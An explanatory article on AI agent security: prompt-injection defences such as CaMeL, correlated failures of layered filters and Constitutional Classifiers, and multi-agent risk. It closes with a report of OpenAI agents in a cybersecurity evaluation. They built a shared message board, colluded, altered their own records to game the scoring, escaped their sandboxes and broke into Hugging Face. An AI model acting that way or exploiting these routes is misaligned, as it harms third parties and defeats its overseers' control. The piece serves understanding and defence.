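| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made the most difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were capable enough to carry out an attacker's instructions and poor at resisting them. Flash Lite completed only about 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks too. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show it is immune, because in large tests, attackers who adapt to their target have broken every leading model tested.

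All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL used the same gap between agents. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked a coordinator agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The instruction didn't change the database agent's plan or the coordinator's, because both treated the records as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated requests from the coordinator as trusted instructions, so its planning model read the planted text and added an email that sent the applicants' data to an outside address, even though each agent ran CaMeL correctly.

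Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that any such team of two or more agents is vulnerable to it if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results to each other. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by splitting each request into an instruction and a set of stored values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives the stored values.

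On a second benchmark, with 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before there is any output. The researchers got reasonable results only after adding a description of each tool's output format. They also ran these tests without any rules at step 5, because the choice of rules would have been arbitrary. With strict rules, a company's system might complete even fewer tasks.

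### What an injected sentence can still do under CaMeL

Untrusted text can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. The shop's program sends the claim to payment or to the clerk depending on the quarantined model's answer. If the sentence about the manager changes that answer to "arrived broken", the shop pays even if the kettle was intact, because CaMeL guarantees only that the payment follows the shop's plan.

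An attacker can also influence the contents of a permitted action. If the plan is to summarize a document and email the summary to a manager, a sentence planted in the document can distort the summary, though it cannot change who receives it. CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely, so if a user copies malicious text from a website into the request, that text goes directly to the planning model.

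Other gaps concern the rules. CaMeL applies them one tool call at a time, which makes it awkward to require that something happen later, such as a reply after every payment. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a diagram of possible steps and checks all paths through it before any tool runs. One of its rules for payments is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

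AG means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means that a value depends on untrusted text. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the plan. The check is deliberately conservative about loops, so it may reject some safe plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that features of the programming language, Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to prove strong claims about where information can flow.

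### Training models to resist

The alternative is to train the model to ignore instructions in outside text. OpenAI trains its models against injections generated by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI found that GPT-Red could break GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), compared with 13% for human testers. A strong attacker should improve training, but a large number of attacks may not, because most of them may be repeats of one attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

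Resistance to indirect injections has improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share withstood in the company's own test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Other tests of the same model were less reassuring. With 1,810 selected attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

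Part of the difference comes from counting attempts. By the product rule, n attempts that each succeed with probability p will succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

OpenAI's own figure gives p = 0.0021, so the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 3%. Gray Swan's attacks were evidently harder to resist as well. Even the lower figure is a problem for a shop that accepts email from anyone, because the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 88%.

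The formula can exaggerate the chance of success because real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced, when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. At that rate, independent attempts would be practically certain to succeed at least once in 200 tries. The actual figure was 78.6%, so in some situations nearly every attempt must have failed. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-try figure to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. As with cheating, the rate depends heavily on the system around the model.

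PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares 22 recent models on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.4% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 7.6%, Claude Fable 5.2 in 10.0% and Grok 4.5 in 91.4%. The margins of error for Astra and Fable overlap, so their order means little. PromptArmor, a security company, built the test from attacks it expected to work, so the figures do not estimate how often ordinary users are attacked. The range still matters to buyers, because a company that chooses a model by price could end up with one that is vulnerable to most of these attacks.

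### Why products use both

Training lowers the rate of successful attacks but doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail, because nobody can list all the ways of phrasing an instruction, and an attacker can keep trying until one works. Willison makes the same objection to filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

CaMeL offers a narrow guarantee. If the interpreter works correctly and the request is trustworthy, outside text cannot add an action to the plan. This holds regardless of the attacker's skill or number of attempts, so CaMeL is the better protection for payments and private records.

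Companies still need models trained to resist instructions in outside text, because some tasks can't be planned in advance. An agent asked to handle an inbox has to read the messages before it can know what to do, so a fixed plan would remove most of its value. Fixed plans also reduce the number of tasks agents complete, though this loss seems to shrink as models improve.

Asking a person to confirm important actions is a common compromise. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask for approval. In a test that simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, and did not measure prompt injection alone, the policy reduced unauthorized transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%, and by GPT-6 Astra from 6.8% to 4.3%. It did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The policy is text that the model may fail to follow, whereas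 the shop's $200 limit is set in code that an email cannot change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

A sensible combination for the refund assistant would use a fixed plan and ordinary code to control who gets paid, how much, and which records the assistant opens. A model would still read the complaint, and one that better resisted injected text would grant fewer wrong refunds. The code would limit each wrong refund to the price of something the sender had bought.

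## Why several safeguards can fail on the same input

The shop can't use payment rules to check whether a complaint is true, and a fixed plan can't stop a chatbot from explaining something dangerous. For such cases, companies usually combine several imperfect safeguards. They train the main model to refuse certain requests. An input filter, often a smaller model, checks each request before the main model answers, and an output filter checks the answer. Monitoring software searches the records later, which may lead the company to close an account but can't undo an answer already given. Anthropic uses all of these safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model and also limits who can use it.

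Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of harmful requests. If they all miss the same 10%, the whole system also misses 10%. The product rule gives a miss rate a thousand times lower, 0.1⁴ or one request in 10,000, because it assumes that the layers fail independently.

### Hard inputs and the variance term

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how inaccurate multiplying individual failure probabilities can be. They studied N-version programming, in which N teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority answer. The same mathematics applies to layers that each try to catch harmful inputs.

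Let θ(x) be the chance that a version fails on input x, if somebody picks the version at random from all those that programmers might have written. On any one input, two versions picked separately both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. The squared average is the rate expected if failures were independent. Because a variance is never negative, the true rate is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

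Suppose 1% of the harmful emails a shop receives are hard to recognize, and two filters each have an even chance of missing them:

| Emails | Share | Chance that one filter misses (θ) | Chance that both miss (θ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Others | 99% | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| All | 100% | about 0.01 | about 0.0025 |

Each filter misses about 1% of the emails. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.01% of the emails, but they both miss 0.25%, about 25 times as many. This is because an email that one filter misses is more likely to be a hard one. About half of the emails the first filter misses are hard, and the second filter misses about half of those, so it misses about one in four of the emails that got past the first, instead of one in a hundred. Adding a third filter of the same kind lowers the share that all of them miss only to 0.125%, and a fourth lowers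 it to about 0.06%.

Neither filter in this example is based on the other, and they fail independently on any given email. Their failures are correlated across emails only because some emails are harder than others. How often they fail also depends on which emails arrive. An attacker who discovers what makes an email hard will send only that kind, and two filters that each missed 1% in the shop's tests will then each miss 25%.

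### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

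The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Taking the same class doesn't explain these shared failures, because a program from Irvine failed on all 323 inputs on which one from Virginia failed.

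Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 180 degrees, as well as when they form an angle of zero. About half the faults appeared in two or more programs.

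Supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students, argued that the experiment's programming had been casual and its testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics had also counted only identical faults, but different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, which is what matters. The reply's strongest evidence is a replication by a NASA group that was led by Eckhardt and included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs that teams had written with a method much closer to the one UCLA recommended, and it also found that the programs did not fail independently.

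Using several versions can still improve reliability, although people have often cited the 1986 result as a reason not to use them at all. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that in the same experiment, groups of three programs with majority voting were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected improvement would have been several hundred times. Some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular group.

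### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the versions come from the same pool of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version to have its own method, with its own hard inputs. For methods A and B, the chance that both versions fail becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

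The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the shop replaces one of its two filters with a different kind that also misses 1% of harmful emails, but a different 1% are hard for it. The share of harmful emails that both filters miss falls from 0.25% to about 0.0075%. But if half of the emails that are hard for one filter are also hard for the other, the share falls only to 0.13%, and about half of the benefit is lost.

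The new filter also has to be good enough on its own. If it failed independently of the other filter but missed 30% of all emails, 0.3% would get past both, which is worse than with two filters of the same kind. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance for Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one for a rather contrived test with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure rather than assume how far versions depend on each other.

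### How often language models make the same mistakes

N-version programming remained a specialty of aircraft and railway engineers, largely because writing a program N times costs about N times as much. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest now that language models write programs cheaply. But the models may all make the same mistakes, which was already a concern with human programmers.

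The largest comparison is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

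These figures measure how often the models gave the same wrong answer when both failed, not how often both failed. They matter most when one model checks another by comparing answers, because a shared wrong answer will look like confirmation.

A shared base model is one cause of these joint failures. Developers often train an existing model further for a new purpose, and the new model inherits many of the old one's gaps. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which could also read images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. In the HuggingFace collection, a shared architecture raised agreement between models by about 8 percentage points, and a shared developer raised it by about 7.

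Shared training data is probably another cause, though it is harder to demonstrate because companies seldom publish their data. Developers collect much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common on the web can end up in models from rival companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Shared data would produce this pattern, but Eckhardt and Lee's explanation also fits. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong may be mostly hard ones with a single tempting wrong answer.

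These similarities distort the results when models grade each other. In the study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that judges favor models similar to themselves, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

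Newer models have not escaped the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best single model managed 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Part of the vote's poor showing comes from including weaker models. Voting also does harm wherever most of the voters are likely to be wrong. If each of three voters has a chance θ of failing on a question, the majority fails with probability

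3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³,

which for θ = 0.6 is 0.65.

### Does it help to use models from different families?

A common precaution is to have a model from one family, such as Llama, checked by a model from another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true. For two particular checkers that wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept it is

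p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted hardly changed. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

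Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of false statements. By the formula, both miss the same 4.2% of statements if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3% if the correlation is 0.26. If the shop kept two checkers from one family, with the 0.36 correlation, but found a pair that each missed only 7%, both would miss 2.8%. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore reduce shared misses more than switching to checkers from different families. In the experiment, the share of false statements that both checkers missed ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

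Adding more checkers also has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each checker judges two opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two checkers that accept both share an error. The shop could ask its models whether a customer qualifies for a refund and, separately, whether she doesn't. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where two models both reject the true statement and accept the false one.

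### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed measurements of a layered design from Anthropic. The design uses filters meant to stop people from getting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of Claude models. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model generated examples from this list, and the researchers trained the filters on them. The input filter reads the whole request. The output filter reads the answer as the main model writes it and estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

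The researchers invited outsiders to try to defeat the system, then ran a sample of these attempts against different combinations of layers:

| Protection | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

The filters stopped far more attempts than the safety training did. The output filter still missed about a quarter of the attempts that got past the other layers. This figure isn't enough to determine how strongly the layers' errors were correlated, because the comparison doesn't include the output filter's miss rate when used alone. The attempts also came from people trying to beat the complete system, so the percentages might differ for other attackers.

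The output filter correctly flagged an answer to one participant, but the software around the filter was slow to stop and sent up to 128 more tokens. This delay made the participant seem to have beaten the system completely.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, too many for a usable product. An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of attempts in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

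The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses a single "exchange" filter to read the request and answer together, because an answer may look harmless on its own. This made the system harder to beat but raised its running cost by half. To reduce that cost, the system first checks every exchange with a smaller filter, which passes only suspicious ones to the larger filter. In the final version, the smaller filter is a probe that reads the main model's activations. It passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, and for these the system combines the probe's score with the larger filter's.

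| System | Relative computing cost of the filters | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange filter | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange filter | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The best-supported result in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* is the saving in computing, with the final system using roughly 1% as much as the main model. The gain in protection over the previous version is much less certain, because testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous version's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. The final system also refused slightly more ordinary requests than the two before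 it. Nobody found a method that worked on all the test questions, but experts outside the contest had found such methods against the previous version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

If two filters both check all traffic and either can block a request, a harmful request has to get past both. But if a smaller filter passes only the requests it flags to a larger one, a harmful request gets through if either filter misses it. For example, if the smaller filter misses 1% of harmful requests and the larger one misses 5% of the rest, the system misses nearly 6%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the smaller filter to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted that it would also flag many harmless exchanges.

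Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate filter than the scores of two separate filters were with each other, even though all three had learned from much the same data. Combining the probe with one filter stopped more attacks than combining two filters, and used less compute. These results are compatible with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that errors were at least as correlated between probes as between written answers, because that study compared probes on two different models, not a probe with a filter that reads text. Probes are not more independent in general, but a probe and a text filter seem to make different mistakes.

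When each of several filters can block a request, their wrongful refusals add up, and the burden on users can be heavy when the potential harm is great. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when the company launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic reduced mistaken blocks in Fable 5.1, but the filters still stopped some harmless requests by design.

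### What makes layers more independent

Giving safeguards different information probably does the most to keep them from failing together. If the shop's filter reads the same email as its decision model, one false sentence can mislead both. A check on how many refunds a customer has received this year uses the shop's own records, which the sender cannot change. The probe in Anthropic's system has a similar advantage because it reads the main model's activations instead of the text.

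Using different methods for different safeguards helps when the methods fail on different inputs. Two language models may make mistakes on the same emails even if their instructions differ. A few lines of code that compare the claimed amount with the price on the order make other kinds of mistakes. Filters based on the same specification can also share its omissions. If Anthropic's constitution left out a dangerous topic, the input and output filters would probably both let it through, even if they were trained well.

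Giving each layer a different owner protects against failures that have little to do with hard inputs, such as a bad update or a stolen password that disables every layer at once. OpenAI called for independent controls after an incident with its own agents in July 2026. Buying a second model from another company does less to reduce the models' errors, judging by the small differences that Kim, Garg and colleagues and Gorbett and colleagues found. Separation also has a drawback. Airbus used independently developed software in the flight controls of its A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues explain that keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defense against mistakes in the requirements.

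The shop can measure how often its layers miss the same bad claims by sending a set of known bad claims to every layer, including claims an earlier layer would have blocked. Normal operation doesn't show this, because later layers never receive the claims that earlier ones block. The shop can test the clerk the same way, since human reviewers can miss the same convincing lies as the models.

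## What happens when many agents share infrastructure

Sending known bad claims through every layer of the refund assistant tests only that assistant. Suppose the shop adds a delivery agent, which answers complaints about late parcels, and a stock agent, which reorders goods. All three pass their own tests, but in use they share things that the tests kept separate:

| What the agents share | How one agent can affect another |
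|---|---|
| Files or memory | The delivery agent writes "compensation approved" in the customer's file, meaning a $10 voucher. The refund assistant reads it as approval for a refund. |
| Credentials | The stock agent logs in with the refund assistant's password. Anyone who gains control of the stock agent can then pay refunds, and the records won't show which agent did it. |
| A service | The stock agent sends so many queries that the order database stops responding, and refund claims pile up on the clerk's desk. |

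Sharing also makes a single discovery matter more. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way around some restriction. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

An average of 1.2 agents end up with the method if they are isolated, but the average rises to about 840 if the agent that finds it can leave it where all the others will read it. Testing a single agent would give the same reassuring figure of one in a thousand in both cases.

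### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, criticized developers for testing AI systems in isolation when the systems would soon be interacting. They distinguish three kinds of failure, depending on the agents' goals and on whether people want the agents to cooperate:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
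| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two copies of the refund assistant pick up the same claim, and both pay it |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | The shop's agent and a supplier's agent both hold out for a better price until the shop runs out of kettles |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete or stay apart | The pricing agents of two rival shops learn to keep kettles expensive |

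Better alignment would not prevent the conflict over kettles, because each agent is doing what its owner wants. Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that can lead to such failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, feedback between systems that adapt to each other, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and new security weaknesses.

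### Could general intelligence first appear in a network?

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) takes the idea of group abilities much further. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. The paper argues that a network of more limited agents might reach this level first, and calls the result "patchwork AGI".

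The paper's argument starts from the uneven skills of individual agents, which have different tools, training and harnesses. Specialized agents are often cheaper than the most capable general model, so companies have a reason to use many of them. Common communication standards let agents find each other and hand over tasks. In the paper's example, four agents can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone: one coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyze trends.

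A single general-purpose agent can now do all four jobs, so the example is less persuasive than it was. Kim, Gu and colleagues' comparison of agent teams also suggests that a network's abilities depend on both its members' skills and how well its tasks can be divided.

Patchwork AGI might be hard to notice because developers evaluate one system at a time and the network might have no single owner. The network's abilities could grow gradually, or jump when somebody introduces better software for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

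Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defense. The first is the design of the environment, with controlled connections to the outside, an identity linking each agent to a legal owner, and automatic halts when activity surges. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. They expect these layers to be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated, but the failures of different software versions and language models have often been correlated. They acknowledge that human approval may become impractical when agents interact in very large numbers.

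### An evaluation with impossible tasks

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization.

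The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified weakness, and the agent must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the "flag". OpenAI had turned off its usual cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

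Many of the tasks were probably impossible, because not every weakness in a program gives access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. The agents got software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. Many research workloads used the same login for it, and the service did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could leave something there for other agents to find.

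### Warnings from April to July

The first known sign came on April 20, when an agent wrote its own file to the package service. On May 12, an agent in a training run could not get a protein database its task required, and it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

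On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until the agents' traffic crashed the service on July 4.

This time the responders discovered the takeover. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and removed the shared login from new research workloads. But the leaders of the incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service and found a new way to leave messages, by putting them in folder names.

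### The message board and the attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents could see the folders it created, and asked them for help. This was the first message on what became the main board, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

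The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. Most of their later actions were attempts to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up. Some agents tried to falsify their own records, and METR found altered tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small experiments.

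One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. The agents also developed mailboxes and a system for objecting to each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they eventually added cryptographic signatures. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the group.

This was collusion in roughly the sense that Hammond and colleagues describe, since OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. The agents also miscoordinated. One gave others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when none replied, and agents sometimes overwrote each other's work.

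The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to understand the scorer. On July 10, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and posted them on the board. Early on July 11, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. About 700 agents took part in total, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been active on the board for some hours.

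The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. They got from one server process to administrator access on several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

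The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part. A third vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea. In its search, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one.

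### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI discovered its agents' role after a July 19 alert about a separate intrusion into its own research systems. In one part of that intrusion, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator rights. The shared storage had let a model use the results of a break-in it had not carried out.

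On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It made the incident public on July 21 and stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

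### Misaligned agents or a badly isolated system?

One reading of the incident emphasizes the agents' behavior, and another the system in which OpenAI ran them. They answer different questions:

| Question | Misaligned behavior | Poor isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Why did agents look for a way out? | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating and exploring forbidden systems | No explanation |
| How did they find each other? | They had learned in training to use improvised channels | A shared service let one agent's messages reach all the others |
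| How did they reach Hugging Face? | They kept going after recognizing that the attack was out of bounds | The service offered an indirect route to the internet |
| Why did nobody stop them sooner? | No agent alerted a person | Staff let the June run continue, and leaders did not learn of the message board |

OpenAI's review of the research model's training supports the first reading. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. During one training run, the model probed forbidden infrastructure increasingly often. In ExploitGym, agents that had more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. The persistence that OpenAI wanted for hard tasks thus became harmful when a task had no solution.

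The failed repair in early July is further evidence that isolation was not the whole problem. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and within two days the agents had found others. Engineers who rely only on isolation have to close every route, because the agents can use any that is left open.

Without better isolation, the agents would have had to be extremely reliable to prevent the attack. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently refuses to break out with probability r. The chance that all of them refuse is r¹²⁰⁰, which is only about 30% when r is 99.9%. A 95% chance would require r to be about 99.996%. The real agents were not independent, since they read each other's messages, and the few that refused or objected did not stop the attack.

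Without the shared service, agents could still have cheated, but only one at a time. METR believes that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the board's results alone, which gives some support to Tomašev and colleagues' concern about group abilities. However, nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so they gained less from complementary skills than from searching in parallel and sharing what they found.

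The attack was a conjunctive dependency in the terms of Spera's proof, because it needed both agents willing to leave their sandboxes and a system that gave them a way out. OpenAI addressed both in its technical report, which calls for several independent security controls, on the assumption that any one of them may fail, and for training that discourages cheating and unauthorized communication. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

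OpenAI has since restricted its research network, expanded automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, and begun to define which behavior staff must escalate. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate by applying a monitor to an incident it already understood, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would catch the next one. OpenAI also found that these attacks could become more than a hundred times rarer in its production harness, a reduction that again comes from the system around the model.

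### What the investigators could not establish

METR and Redwood's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They focused on events from July 7 to July 13 and did not examine how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. Their report is therefore independent evidence about what the agents did and wrote, but the account of the earlier warnings and the July 19 intrusion comes mainly from OpenAI.

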